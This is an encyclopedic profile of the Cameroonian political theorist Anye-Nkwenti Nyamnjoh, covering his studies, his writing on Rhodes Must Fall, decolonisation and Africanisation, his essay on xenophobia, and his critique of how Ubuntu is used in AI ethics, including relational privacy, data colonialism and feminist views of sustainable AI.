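# Anye Nyamnjoh: Career, Writings and Views on AI Ethics

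## Education, posts at the University of Cape Town, and the route to AI ethics

Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh is a Cameroonian political theorist who works on the ethics of new technologies at the University of Cape Town (UCT). He is a senior research officer at the EthicsLab, a research group in the university's Faculty of Health Sciences, where he coordinates a programme on what African philosophy, history, literature and social thought (together, the "African humanities") can contribute to technology ethics. Wellcome, a British health research foundation, funds the programme. Most of his earlier writing is about universities and who counts as an African scholar.

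Nyamnjoh's contribution to AI ethics mainly concerns the use of Ubuntu, a southern African ethical tradition often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". Writers on AI ethics often present Ubuntu as an alternative to the individualism they see in Western approaches. In the essay *Beyond a buzzword* (Afrika Techno Policy, July 2025), Nyamnjoh asks what this changes. He wants scholars to look past Ubuntu's presence in an argument and ask "what it is allowed to do" there. It might change how people reason about consent or about who governs data, or it might only add an African reference to an otherwise unchanged framework. He has published little on AI so far, mostly short pieces from 2025.

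### Studies in Cape Town and Cambridge

Nyamnjoh came to Cambridge "from Cameroon via South Africa", as he wrote in *Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh's thoughts at the end of his Cambridge PhD*. He took his undergraduate and master's degrees at UCT, according to the author notes to *Moral Eyes* (2018), by Swartz, Nyamnjoh and colleagues. He then lectured there part-time in political studies and philosophy, teaching the politics of Africa and the Global South as well as business ethics. His biographies from UCT, Cambridge and his publisher do not give the subjects of the two degrees. A 2017 article of his lists the address of UCT's Department of Political Studies, but that could equally reflect his teaching or his studies.

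By March 2018 he was a researcher at the Human Sciences Research Council, South Africa's public institute for social research. He studied restitution, or what people should do now about past injustice. For *Moral Eyes*, he and four co-authors drew on interviews with university students in four countries. Privilege rested mainly on race in South Africa, language in Cameroon, ethnicity in Sierra Leone, and religion, mixed with ethnicity and language, in Nigeria. The book adds people who inherit an unjust benefit and people who resist to the usual categories of victims, perpetrators and bystanders. Three of the five co-authors later wrote about the research process. In *Researching the south on its own terms as a matter of justice*, Breakey, Nyamnjoh and Swartz (2021) ask how scholars in the Global South can produce their own theory when the North dominates knowledge production.

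The political event behind much of this work took place on his own campus. On 9 March 2015 Chumani Maxwele, a black student at UCT, threw containers of human faeces at a bronze statue of Cecil Rhodes, the British mining magnate and colonial politician. *#RhodesMustFall*, an article in the *African Studies Review*, treats this as an important catalyst for Rhodes Must Fall, a student movement that first targeted the statue but also set out to confront institutional racism, widen access to education and reform a Eurocentric curriculum. Members demanded "decolonisation" instead of "transformation", the usual South African word for racial change in institutions, because they thought "transformation" had come to mean surface change.

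Nyamnjoh's *The Phenomenology of Rhodes Must Fall* (2017) tries to explain the movement's origin and its internal quarrels. He takes the concept of alienation from the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, who defines it as a deficient relation to oneself, to other people and to the world. A person can be alienated in a social role when something prevents them from making it their own. Nyamnjoh argues that black students at UCT could not fully take up the role of student because the statues, the mostly white senior staff and the curriculum all conveyed that their history was inferior.

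He then applies the concept to the movement. Some activists defended a single idea of authentic blackness, and black students who were middle class or wanted to work with white students could feel "not black enough". Activists also increasingly asked white students to keep silent. Nyamnjoh draws on Hegel, for whom an unalienated relation requires mutual recognition, and argues that some activists sought recognition without being willing to give it in return. He accepts that there were good reasons for silencing white students, including the long marginalisation of black voices, but not for making the silence permanent.

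Nyamnjoh is unusually open about the article's weak points. He writes that he was "never an RMF insider" and may have missed moments of mutual recognition that a member would have seen. He answers that members may be too close to the movement to notice when recognition is absent, but admits that this leaves something of a stalemate. He also reports that an audience member criticised his use of Hegel as Eurocentric. He replies that ideas have travelled in both directions, though never between equals. Steve Biko and Frantz Fanon, both heroes of the movement, drew on Hegel, and the historian Susan Buck-Morss has argued that the Haitian revolution may have inspired Hegel's dialectic of master and slave.

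Nyamnjoh earned his doctorate in Politics and International Studies at Trinity Hall, Cambridge. The university's repository dates his thesis 25 February 2022 and lists Adam Branch as adviser and a Cambridge Africa Scholarship from the Cambridge Trust. In the thesis, *Decolonisation, Africanisation, and Epistemic Citizenship in post-Rhodes Must Fall South African Universities*, he asks whether decolonising a university means making it more African. He had already addressed that question as a doctoral candidate in a talk at UCT, *Is Decolonization Africanization?*. When he finished, he hoped to become a lecturer and researcher in South Africa. He planned to continue working on intellectual decolonisation and looked forward to "developing new research interests", which he did not name.

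People use "intellectual decolonisation" to mean quite different things. In its older sense, decolonisation is the end of foreign rule and the start of self-government. The intellectual version extends the idea to knowledge: what universities teach, whose concepts they use, and whom they treat as an authority on Africa. In his review article *Against Decolonization* (2024), Nyamnjoh describes a dispute over whether this extension makes sense. The historian Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni thinks that Africa is still caught in a colonial world order and that the way out begins with knowledge. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò wants to limit the word to politics and economics. He argues that applying it to ideas obliges Africans to give up anything with a colonial past, as though they could not adopt a foreign idea and make it their own. Nyamnjoh agrees that this restrictive kind of decolonisation exists,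 but he doesn't think it discredits the other kinds. He also thinks Táíwò picks the wrong representatives for it, since the two African thinkers Táíwò discusses most openly, Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o and Kwasi Wiredu, are moderates.

### The EthicsLab and his post there

The EthicsLab belongs to UCT's Department of Medicine and is based at the Neuroscience Institute, next to the teaching hospital Groote Schuur. Its founding director is Jantina de Vries, who works on global health ethics, genomics and emerging technologies. In June 2026 she marked her promotion to full professor with a public lecture, which UCT News covered in *Living ethically in an unethical world* (2026). The co-director, Francis Nyamnjoh, is a professor of anthropology who studies mobility, belonging and citizenship, according to the EthicsLab's *Prof Francis Nyamnjoh* page. He is easy to confuse with Anye Nyamnjoh because they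 share a surname, a workplace and an interest in belonging.

The EthicsLab is a small group. It lists one senior lecturer and three senior research officers below the two directors, along with research associates and students. The group studies AI, genomics, neuroscience and robotics, and leads a two-year master's degree in global health ethics. Another project, led by Caesar Atuire of the University of Ghana, is developing an index of solidarity for organisations that fund global health.

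Two of the lab's working concepts come from Francis Nyamnjoh. "Incompleteness" means that no person or body of knowledge is whole on its own, so everyone is always indebted to others. "Conviviality" is the way of living together that this calls for. In Wellcome's public record of the grant, *Incompleteness and the ethics of new and emerging health technologies*, the applicants turn this into a working rule that nobody knows best, but everybody has something important to contribute. The EthicsLab also holds that ethics is political because ethics and power relations shape each other, which partly explains why a political theorist works in a department of medicine.

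Accounts of his job differ slightly. According to the EthicsLab's *Dr Anye Nyamnjoh* page, he "coordinates" the research development programme, which includes webinars, retreats and residencies. In his own profile at the University of Cape Town's Neuroscience Institute, *Dr Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh*, he writes that he is "leading" it. The grantholders on Wellcome's record are de Vries and Francis Nyamnjoh. Most likely the two directors are responsible for the grant and Anye Nyamnjoh runs the programme from day to day, so "coordinates" is the safer word.

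Nyamnjoh's UCT profiles do not give the date he joined. By August 2023, when the journal *Social Dynamics* published his *Is decolonisation Africanisation?*, he was a senior research officer at UCT and was already working on technology. This suggests he arrived in the eighteen months after the thesis.

In his Neuroscience Institute profile, Nyamnjoh writes, "I am a political theorist". The institute lists him as a "Neuroethics Researcher". He could also be called a philosopher, since he has taught philosophy and speaks to philosophy departments. The notice for *Ubuntu in AI Ethics*, a philosophy seminar he gave at Stellenbosch University in October 2025, gives his background as political philosophy and African studies.

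### Ubuntu and relational personhood

The Ethics Lab describes its understanding of the human as relational, and *Ethics in Action*, a University of Cape Town article for alumni, lists "personhood in an AI age" among the lab's research topics. Relational personhood is the view that being a person depends on one's relations with others, not only on individual capacities such as reason. Ubuntu is its best-known expression. This dependence can be understood in different ways, and African philosophers have argued for decades about how much of personhood comes from the community.

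The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti gave the strong answer in 1984, that personhood is something people achieve. *Artificial Selfhood and Communal Becoming* (Tjabane, 2025) quotes him as saying that it is "not given simply because one is born of human seed". In his view, a newborn is a human being but not yet a person in the full sense. The child becomes one over the years by taking part in a community and carrying out its obligations, so personhood comes in degrees and somebody can fail to achieve it.

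Kwame Gyekye, a Ghanaian philosopher, thought this went too far. He agreed that people are born into communities that shape them, but argued that people can also reason and make moral judgements, and so can question and reject what their community does. He therefore held that the community only partly makes a person, a position he called moderate communitarianism.

The dispute matters most where a community and one of its members want different things. If the community confers personhood, as Menkiti holds, a dissenter seems to have little basis for objecting, and Gyekye's view looks safer. A defender of Menkiti can answer that he is describing moral achievement, which is separate from the basic respect people owe every human being. This seems a fair reply, but it makes Menkiti's claim less radical than it first sounds. An appeal to Ubuntu therefore does not settle much by itself in questions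 about technology. Suppose a village wants to share its medical records with a company and one resident refuses. Followers of Menkiti and of Gyekye could both cite "a person is a person through other persons" and still disagree about whether the refusal should hold. In *Beyond a buzzword*, Nyamnjoh mentions relational personhood as one of the ideas people invoke Ubuntu for, but does not side with either Menkiti or Gyekye.

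### From universities to technology

Nyamnjoh's profiles do not explain how he came to write about AI, so this account infers the order from dates. Up to 2022 he published on students, universities and knowledge, including a chapter that year on academic freedom and the decolonial turn, written with the higher education researcher Thierry Luescher. In 2023 he co-wrote a short commentary in global health ethics on a paper by de Vries and Bridget Pratt about whose knowledge that field leaves out. His work on AI followed in 2025, with the Ubuntu essay in July, the Stellenbosch seminar in October, and his article about the lab's programme, *Shaping the future of technology ethics from Africa* (2025), in December.

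His colleague De Vries took up a related question in *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* (2024), which grew out of a keynote address. She complains that outsiders picture Africa as poor in theory, and that the one theory they seem to think worth mentioning is relational ontology, the idea that relations are basic to what things are. Her subtitle refers to "the limits of Ubuntu". The paper appeared a year before Nyamnjoh's essay, and the two very likely discussed it, though he does not cite her there.

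The job may explain his change of subject as much as any intellectual plan does, but his way of arguing changed less than his topic. In the 2017 article he wrote that hiring more black lecturers was necessary but not sufficient for decolonising a curriculum, because a black lecturer might care only about Kant. Later, in *Is it time to abandon decolonisation?*, his review of Táíwò's book for African Arguments, he took the book's main lesson to be a warning against letting decolonisation become a "buzzword". By 2025 he had a similar concern about Ubuntu, and in the abstract for the Stellenbosch seminar he warned that using it uncritically "risks tokenism". In each case he doubts that including something African is enough, and asks what it does once included.

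Nyamnjoh also continued to write about the older subject. He was already working on technology when the *Social Dynamics* article on African universities came out. In *The right to belong imperfectly*, an article about xenophobia in South Africa for the magazine *Africa Is a Country*, he argues that people there read more into a foreigner's wrongdoing than into a citizen's.

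## Who counts as African: belonging, knowledge and inclusion

Africanising a university means making it more African, whether in its staff, curriculum, languages or research questions. South Africans often use "Africanise" and "decolonise" interchangeably. Nyamnjoh examined whether the two words mean the same thing in his doctoral thesis, and again in his 2023 article for *Social Dynamics*. He thinks most of the difficulty lies in the word "African". A university that sets out to represent Africans needs some idea of who they are, and people at South African universities disagree about that.

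### Is decolonisation the same as Africanisation?

In *Decolonisation, Africanisation, and Epistemic Citizenship in post-Rhodes Must Fall South African Universities*, Nyamnjoh asks a descriptive and a normative question about Africanisation. The descriptive question is in what ways critics find South African universities not African enough. One critic might point to the mostly white professors, another to a philosophy course with no African authors, and a third to the language of the lectures. The normative question is whether Africanisation is a good way to think about decolonisation, and what its limits are. Someone could agree that activists mean Africanisation when they call for decolonisation but still think activists should want something else.

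Nyamnjoh seems to have begun without a settled answer. In the talk he gave at UCT as a doctoral candidate, he said the meaning of decolonisation was still forming, and asked whether parts of it might go "well beyond a discourse of Africanization".

Nyamnjoh interviewed 31 graduate students and academic staff, observed debates and read university documents. He chose UCT, Stellenbosch and the University of the Western Cape because they have different racial histories. The pandemic disrupted the fieldwork, so most of the interviews come from UCT, where he found people through friends and through networks already debating decolonisation. This is a reasonable way to learn how people argue about the subject, but it can't show how common each view is, because people who join such networks already care about the question.

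Nyamnjoh's thesis introduces the term "epistemic citizenship" for membership, and its limits, in a community that produces knowledge. A scholar can have an African passport and a post at an African university and still hear from colleagues that the work is not really African. Nyamnjoh uses the term to study how people decide who and what counts as African. He pairs it with the "politics of belonging", an idea he takes from the sociologist Nira Yuval-Davis. When people discuss an identity, they produce norms for judging whether they and others belong to it. Nyamnjoh's 2024 review article lists some of the norms that scholars apply to one another, which concern the questions a person researches, the audience, the theories and the language. A Kenyan physicist who writes in English about dark matter for an American journal would fail most of these tests despite her nationality.

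### Race, nation and indigeneity

He begins his case against treating the two words as synonyms by noting that nobody can make a university more African without some account of what "African" means. People usually appeal to ancestry, race, citizenship, language or politics to settle this, rather than to first principles. Adopting any one of these criteria leaves out people who would qualify under another, so a project that aims to include Africans can exclude some of them.

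He found that people at UCT and Stellenbosch aspired to an inclusive, "Afropolitan" identity, which treats being African as compatible with mixture and with ties to the rest of the world. He also found disputes, along lines of race, nation and indigeneity, over who was being left out.

Nyamnjoh's evidence on race comes from the Rhodes Must Fall movement and the black students who felt "not black enough" for it. In the 2017 article, he traces their exclusion partly to a misreading of intersectionality, the idea from black feminist thought that racism, sexism and other kinds of oppression combine differently in different lives. He argues that some activists turned this into a ranking in which the most oppressed person was also the most authentically black. Others called the result a "race to the bottom". He includes himself among those who did not fit, as a middle-class black student who did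 not readily identify with the movement's language of "black pain". He also considers the objection that he has described only the loudest activists, and replies that many others may have silently agreed and that harmful views deserve criticism however few people hold them. The second reply is better, since he has no evidence of what the silent people thought.

In a short passage on nationality in the same article, he writes that calls for decolonisation were becoming xenophobic by 2016, and that activists often treated black South Africans as the only people who should benefit. He found this ironic because colonial powers had drawn the borders in question. Times Higher Education's *South African transformation must not slide into academic xenophobia* describes a related tension in university hiring, between pan-African recruitment and the effort to change the racial make-up of the staff.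 It puts international staff at 24 to 25 per cent at UCT and the University of the Witwatersrand. South African employment equity law favours black candidates only if they are citizens. A university that hires a Cameroonian political theorist therefore becomes more African in one sense, but the hire doesn't count as progress under that law.

Even a language can be hard to classify as indigenous. Much of the literature Nyamnjoh cites in the *Social Dynamics* article concerns Afrikaans, which developed from Dutch at the Cape and later became a language of the apartheid state. In 2021 Stellenbosch University wanted national policy to recognise it as indigenous, and the Democratic Alliance, a political party, launched a petition for the same purpose. Daily Maverick's *Afrikaans Language* recounts that one writer in the dispute concluded that standard Afrikaans had both obvious indigenous and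 obvious non-indigenous characteristics. A Democratic Alliance politician then accused the writer of agreeing with the rival African National Congress. Afrikaans took shape in Africa and many of its speakers are not white, but the apartheid government also forced it on black schoolchildren. Somebody who wanted to Africanise Stellenbosch could use this history to argue for keeping Afrikaans or for dropping it.

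A defender of Africanisation can accept all these examples and still insist that a university in Africa must answer to Africans. Sebola-Samanyanga, Nkosi and Peter (2025) argue in *The Lingering Coloniality of Knowledge* that colonial ways of thinking still dominate South African curricula and hold back both decolonisation and Africanisation. On this view, arguments about who belongs are a weak reason to delay, since governments run programmes for the poor even though people disagree about who is poor.

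Nyamnjoh accepts much of this. He had already called black representation among lecturers necessary, though insufficient, and he wants scholars to engage with Africa "in all its specificities", as he put it in African Arguments. In 2023 he concluded that "Africanisation" sounds so natural as a name for decolonisation that people overlook the boundary-drawing it involves. This is easier to defend than the claim that universities should stop trying to become more African. Knowing that people disagree about the word "African" may make a hiring committee more careful, but it doesn't settle whether to appoint a black South African or a Zimbabwean when both are good candidates for the same post.

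### What he takes from Táíwò

Nyamnjoh found a similar dispute among philosophers and historians. He reviewed Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò's *Against Decolonisation* twice, in 2022 and 2024. In the second review, he suggests that the book makes more sense as a reply to an insult from Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni, who had named Táíwò as an example of African scholars "enchanted by Euro-modernity", meaning that they still had a colonial mentality. Táíwò answers that the term "Euro-modernity" gives Europe too much credit, because other people helped to develop modern ideas, even if those ideas first came together in Europe, and colonial rule often held modernity back in Africa.

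For Nyamnjoh, calling one African scholar decolonised and another enchanted is another case of the politics of belonging, because it judges which of them is properly African. The charge of enchantment is also hard to rebut, because if a scholar says she adopted a foreign idea because she found it convincing, her critics can reply that a colonised mind would say the same.

Nyamnjoh accepts Táíwò's warning about where this leads. In African Arguments he describes Táíwò's target as "decolonisation-as-confinement", which allows Africans only certain topics, tones and forms of expression. He says he has met people who think Africans should give up their "English" names as relics of a colonised self. Táíwò thinks this attitude underrates Africans and confuses what colonisers set out to do with what merely happened while they ruled. Nyamnjoh places Táíwò alongside the Beninese philosopher Paulin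 Hountondji, who did not want a fixed idea of authenticity to dictate what African philosophers study, and Souleymane Bachir Diagne of Senegal, who wants to keep the meaning of "African" open.

Nyamnjoh does not accept that scholars should therefore stop talking about decolonising knowledge. In the 2024 review he complains that Táíwò keeps his real targets, Ndlovu-Gatsheni and the Latin American school of decolonial theory, mostly in the footnotes. Táíwò often agrees with Kwasi Wiredu, one of the two moderates he discusses in the main text. Nyamnjoh argues that Táíwò can reject intellectual decolonisation as a whole only because he has first reduced it to its "xenophobic intellectual expressions". Nyamnjoh is also a little impatient with the complaint that decolonial theorists explain everything by colonialism, which he thinks is probably right but compares to pointing out that Marxists talk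 a lot about class.

Nyamnjoh prefers what he calls critical universalism, the view that scholars can study Africa in its particulars and still look for concepts and values that people everywhere could share. Following the translation scholar Michael Cronin, he wants to avoid both treating contact with outsiders as contamination and erasing differences in the name of universalism.

It isn't obvious how much Nyamnjoh and Táíwò still disagree. Both reject a purge of foreign ideas and see value in Wiredu's work. Their remaining disagreement is largely about the word "decolonisation". Táíwò could say that keeping it lends respectability to the purists. But returning to the older meaning would not bring as much clarity as he hopes. Táíwò (2022), in *What, After All, Is Decolonisation?*, concedes that even this meaning was "a bit fuzzy" at the boundaries and overlooked the differences between kinds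 of colony. Those differences matter in South Africa, a settler colony where independence from Britain left a white minority in power, so the end of foreign rule did not complete decolonisation.

### Inclusion in global health ethics

In 2023 Nyamnjoh brought the same concerns to a debate about medicine. Jantina de Vries, the EthicsLab's director, had written a paper with Bridget Pratt on epistemic injustice, the wrong of discounting people as sources of knowledge. They described how global health ethics leaves out ideas from the global South and proposed inclusion as the remedy. *Solidarity and its decoloniality in global health ethics*, a later article that takes up their proposal, reports that they wanted southern knowledge to become "visible and valued" and called for zones of dialogue between North and South. *Decolonizing global health*, a literature review, summarises their complaint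 that researchers in poorer countries are more likely to be published in international journals if they frame their work in northern terms.

Nyamnjoh and the bioethicist Cornelius Ewuoso responded in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. They praised the paper and supported its aim, but had doubts about what inclusion would involve.

They first question the division of the world into North and South. It describes power well enough, since most of the money and the leading journals are in the North, but it is a less reliable guide to where ideas come from or who owns them. If informed consent is a "northern" idea, a Ghanaian doctor who defends it seems to be speaking for somebody else. Nyamnjoh made much the same point in 2017, when he defended his use of Hegel.

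They also warned that some forms of inclusion produce exclusion. Suppose an international committee reserves a seat for the African view of personhood. Whoever fills the seat will probably side with either Menkiti or Gyekye and leave the other's view out. The committee might then believe it had heard the African view and stop seeking others.

The remaining worry is that inclusion can limit what the people included are expected to contribute. Organisers who want something recognisably African may invite an ethicist from Lagos but have little interest in her work on hospital budgets. De Vries came close to raising this worry herself in her 2024 complaint about outsiders and relational ontology.

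Pratt and de Vries could fairly answer that none of this counts against inclusion done well, and Nyamnjoh and Ewuoso would probably agree. In their published response, *Epistemic justice in bioethics* (2023), de Vries and Pratt thanked Nyamnjoh and Ewuoso along with the other commentators, and wrote that their viewpoint "would need to be expanded by others". The harder problem is how an institution would notice that it was confining someone, because it can count the African authors it publishes much more easily than the papers that African authors decided not to write.

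### The right to belong imperfectly

Nyamnjoh's June 2026 essay on xenophobia is about membership of a country, where the stakes are higher. He wrote it during anti-migrant protests, vigilante activity and attacks on foreigners in South African cities. Anti-immigrant groups then set 30 June as an unofficial deadline for all undocumented migrants to leave. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Whither African Solidarity?* (2026), the sociologist Ebenezer Obadare found it especially upsetting that Africans were attacking other Africans in a country where Ubuntu had become a mantra.

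Nyamnjoh asks why people read more into an offence when a foreigner commits it. If a man from Durban robs a shop, people may explain the robbery by poverty, unemployment, family breakdown or bad policing. They may despise him and want him in prison, but they don't question whether he is South African. If a man from Harare commits the same robbery, they treat it as proof that he should never have been in the country, and often as evidence about Zimbabweans or migrants in general.

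Nyamnjoh calls this difference "citizenship as moral insulation". The man from Durban can still be punished or blamed, but his citizenship protects his place in the community. He can fail badly and still belong, which is what Nyamnjoh means by a right to belong imperfectly. The man from Harare lacks this protection, so his place always depends on his conduct. This burden falls mostly on poor African migrants, undocumented people, informal traders and anyone South Africans call *makwerekwere*, a derogatory word for African foreigners.

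Nyamnjoh accepts that the law may treat citizens and non-citizens differently, and that states may control entry, restrict voting and deport people. In his account, a society becomes xenophobic when it treats this legal difference as a moral one and regards non-citizens as less trustworthy or less deserving.

A nationalist can accept the description and still defend the double standard by arguing that citizens belong by right, while foreigners are present on conditions. On this view, a foreigner who commits a crime also abuses the country's hospitality, so people are right to judge him more harshly. Nyamnjoh replies that legal status may change an act's legal consequences, such as deportation, but asks why it should change the act's moral weight. When it does, he argues, people's judgement is also shaped by their fears about scarcity, purity and ownership of the country.

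This reply is too quick. Most people think worse of a guest who steals from his host than of a stranger who does the same, because the guest has also betrayed a trust. Nyamnjoh needs to say why a migrant is unlike a guest, and there are good reasons. A householder owns the house, but it is far from clear that citizens own a country in the same way. A migrant who works, pays rent and buys from local shops is also not living on anyone's generosity. And even if one man did betray a trust, his neighbours from the same country did not. This last point is closest to the essay, which repeatedly criticises extending one person's guilt to a whole group.

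Nyamnjoh is more persuasive on how the anti-migrant argument shifts in practice. When challenged, speakers say they object only to undocumented migrants. He takes this position seriously, since a state may distinguish between lawful and unlawful residence. But the speakers soon return to talking about foreigners, or about anyone who looks or sounds foreign. He cites a 2025 judgment against Operation Dudula, an anti-migrant group, in which a South African court held that private individuals may not demand people's documents, harass those they take for foreigners or block their access to services.

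Nyamnjoh writes that the grievances behind the protests, including unemployment, crime and failing clinics, are real, but that people blame them on foreigners who did not cause them. He gives no figures for the double standard itself and relies on his reading of public rhetoric and on earlier scholarship, including Francis Nyamnjoh's. Researchers could test the claim by comparing how newspapers report similar crimes by citizens and foreigners, or by giving survey respondents the same crime story with only the offender's nationality changed.

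## What Ubuntu should change in AI ethics

In a July 2025 essay for Afrika Techno Policy, Nyamnjoh discussed the growing number of papers that bring Ubuntu into AI ethics. He welcomes the turn to African moral and political thought, but he finds that many of the papers follow the same pattern. An author lists harms of AI, such as biased systems, lost privacy or the absence of Africans from global debates, then introduces Ubuntu as a counterpoint and affirms care, solidarity, harmony and shared responsibility. Nyamnjoh writes that the discussion "often stalls" at this point.

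Nyamnjoh thinks the harms are real and the values are good, but he objects that papers never explain how the values would address the harms. For example, a paper might begin with a foreign company that collects African data cheaply and end by recommending solidarity. A reader still wouldn't know what the company has to do differently, or whether a paper about fairness would have given the same advice.

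He describes this as treating Ubuntu as a "general ethical orientation rather than a critical method". He doesn't define either term, but his examples make it fairly clear that an orientation is a guide to which values to care about, while a critical method gives people grounds for rejecting or rebuilding a concept they already use, such as consent.

The essay closes with questions that a reader could ask of any paper applying Ubuntu to AI ethics. Does Ubuntu change what is ethically at stake? Does it lead to different reasoning, obligations or governance? Does it challenge the authority of the dominant approaches? Or does the author mention it only to signal respect for cultural difference? The question about reasoning and governance is the easiest to apply, because a reader can delete the word "Ubuntu" from a recommendation and check whether the recommendation changes. The question about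 authority is harder, because an author can criticise Western dominance throughout a paper and still recommend a standard impact assessment.

A sceptic might ask why Ubuntu has to change anything. A rule against biased software is no worse because both Ubuntu and liberal ideas of fairness support it, and people may follow it more willingly if they already accept the reasons for it. Nyamnjoh could accept this, since he mainly criticises papers that promise an alternative and don't deliver one. But some papers promise less, and it would be unfair to hold them to the same standard.

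### Privacy, consent and data colonialism

Nyamnjoh's most developed example of how Ubuntu could change AI ethics is privacy. In the usual liberal model, privacy is a person's right to control access to their data, and consent is a single transaction that makes collecting it legitimate. Nyamnjoh gives three reasons to doubt that individuals can exercise such rights alone: data about one person affect other people, the knowledge that companies extract is a collective product because it comes from patterns across a whole population, and the uses of data often reinforce existing inequalities. He would therefore treat privacy as "relational integrity", in which the ethical use of data depends on collective responsibility, oversight and mutual recognition instead of isolated permissions.

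He connects this to data colonialism, the claim that large-scale data extraction follows the same logic colonial powers used to take land, labour and resources. A company that wants a population's data can approach people one at a time and treat each person's consent as permission to extract it. If the people in the data are interdependent, one person's consent cannot justify sending the data abroad when the consequences fall on many others. The objection therefore applies to the consent that made the extraction look legitimate, and not only to the misuse of somebody's personal data.

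An example, which is not Nyamnjoh's, illustrates the difference. Suppose 3,000 adults in a town of 10,000 give their medical records and DNA to a company building software to predict kidney disease. Each understands the consent form and signs it freely, and the company removes their names. The data still show that the disease runs in certain families and is twice as common in one neighbourhood. One woman refused to take part but her brother agreed, so anyone who can identify him can also estimate her risk. An insurer could raise prices for the whole neighbourhood, including people who gave no data.

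Individual consent requires that each participant be informed, choose freely and be able to withdraw. The company has met these conditions. The sister refused to give a sample, but the dataset still contains what her brother's sample reveals about her.

On a relational account, the data collectors would have had to consider her before they began. The town would need a body with the power to set conditions, where people who gave no data could also speak. It might forbid sales to insurers, or require that the local clinic get the finished software. It would also have to keep meeting after everyone had signed, because companies find new uses for old data.

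A liberal can reply that the sister has a right to privacy too, and that a law could stop insurers from using the data. That would close much of the gap. But the brother and sister would then each have a right to control the same fact, and it is hard to decide whose choice should win under a theory of individual control. The relational account at least treats the decision as shared, but it doesn't settle how they should make it, or whether the sister should have a veto if the town's committee approved the project over her objection.

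Another difficulty is that Nyamnjoh describes the change as one from individual control to "collective ownership", and collective owners can still sell. A town council that owned the dataset could license it to the highest bidder, and the extraction would continue with the council's approval. He also mentions proposals for a data commons, in which people treat data as a shared resource instead of a commodity. A commons fits his argument better, though he doesn't name the proposals or explain how it would keep buyers out.

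Nyamnjoh does not credit Ubuntu with all of this. He writes of relational frameworks "like but not limited to Ubuntu" and includes feminist ethics among them. A feminist with no interest in Ubuntu could also have argued for the change he describes in most detail, which is a problem only if Ubuntu has to contribute something unique.

### Mensah and van Wynsberghe on women and the environment

Nyamnjoh names only two authors, Modestha Mensah and Aimee van Wynsberghe. Van Wynsberghe directs the Sustainable AI Lab at the University of Bonn. Mensah was a doctoral student at the University of Ghana when she won a scholarship to spend 2023 at the lab, according to the University of Bonn's *Bonn Sustainable AI Lab in Ghana*. That June she gave a talk, *Sustainable AI meets African Feminism*, listed on Bonn's *Modestha Mensah* page.

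Nyamnjoh cites "Mensah & van Wynsberghe (2025)" under two headings without giving a title. The passage on feminism closely matches *Sustainable AI Meets Feminist African Ethics*, which appeared in *AI and Ethics* that year. The passage on the environment is about African AI policy, and it's unclear from the essay whether it describes another part of that paper or a second paper.

The feminist argument begins with who bears AI's burdens. Co-Liberative Computing's *Reading Feminist AI From the Global South*, a reading group's summary of the paper, lists mining, electronic waste, health risks and unpaid labour among those that fall heavily on African women. Much of the debate on "sustainable AI" leaves these out because it focuses on emissions and waste. Nyamnjoh adds the example of women farmers and caregivers in rural areas, whom mines and waste sites often displace or harm.

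Mensah and van Wynsberghe then turn the same criticism on Ubuntu. A community can look harmonious because women do the caring and men make the decisions, and someone with a patriarchal reading of Ubuntu would praise the harmony without asking who maintains it. Nyamnjoh admires them for confronting these hierarchies within African ethics instead of treating Ubuntu as good in every form. Their version covers both power between men and women and what people owe each other in a given place. It would also change what assessors count, so a report on a new data centre might have to include the hours that women spend nursing relatives made ill by the waste, as well as the electricity bill.

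This is a better example of critical method than the privacy case, because Ubuntu also changes in the process. It is less clear how much Ubuntu contributes, since the feminism supplies most of the criticism. Mensah and van Wynsberghe could answer that Ubuntu supplies the standard. If people become persons through one another, an arrangement that uses up some of them for the benefit of the rest fails that standard.

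Nyamnjoh attributes to Mensah and van Wynsberghe the view that nature is a living part of a chain of relations that also includes ancestors, deities and future generations. On this view, pollution breaks a spiritual and moral order, whereas regulators usually measure it as carbon, energy or depleted resources. A government that serves citizens of many faiths, or none, would find it hard to write this view into law, but it could still use the part about future generations, which many secular people accept.

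Mensah and van Wynsberghe make a similar argument about "ethical dumping", which means placing data extraction and digital waste sites in Africa because the rules there are weak. They call it a breach of interdependence and solidarity, whereas people tend to describe it as a failure of consent or compliance. A company that obeys every local rule has done nothing wrong if the problem is non-compliance, but on the Ubuntu account it has still harmed people to whom it owed something. Nyamnjoh finds this argument forceful but "light on procedural detail", since it doesn't lead to any particular policy tool or institution.

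### Two papers that use Ubuntu

Nyamnjoh doesn't name any paper that follows the pattern he criticises, so the fairest way to test his criticism is to read likely candidates. *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion* (Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard, 2022), an early and often cited candidate, argues that Ubuntu can supply the virtues, procedures and outcomes needed to put universal AI principles into practice.

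The paper fits his description closely. Gwagwa and his co-authors first describe how AI could exclude Africans. Companies use Congolese cobalt and African data while Africans have little say, and datasets miss people who are uncounted or too poor to attract interest. They then present Ubuntu as a source of generosity, hospitality, compassion and friendliness. They promise procedures but describe none, writing instead that communitarianism can be a virtue, a procedure and an outcome at once, which gives developers very little to act on.

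In their defence, they never promised the transformation that Nyamnjoh looks for. They ask openly whether Ubuntu should replace universal values or reinforce them, and choose to reinforce them. They also say that using an African value would bring "practical and symbolic" benefits, and symbolic inclusion was arguably worth something in 2022, when they thought discussion of AI's ethical challenges for Africa had only just begun. Their most concrete demand is that Africans should decide on what terms they are included. It's a good demand, but it rests on fairness and could be made without Ubuntu.

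Nyamnjoh would probably object more to how Gwagwa and colleagues treat unity. They blame a "neoliberal divisive agenda" for the insistence that Africa is not homogeneous, and they think this insistence has kept African philosophers from a common position. Nyamnjoh has worked on how people draw the boundaries of Africanness, so he would be unlikely to accept that disagreement among African philosophers comes mainly from outsiders.

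*The Ubuntu Way* (Odero, Nderitu and Samuel, 2024) does better. It proposes a framework of four ethical principles for AI in health research. Researchers should work openly and for the good of the whole community (communalism), promote harmony and mutual support, choose research that empowers communities, and involve communities in decisions. The paper pairs each principle with others already in international guidelines, such as justice, transparency and accountability.

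The pairing causes trouble because, under communalism, they explain beneficence, the duty to do good, as seeking the greatest good for the greatest number. That is the classic slogan of utilitarianism, which Gwagwa and his co-authors say African ethicists seem to reject. If Ubuntu can support both positions, the label offers little guidance.

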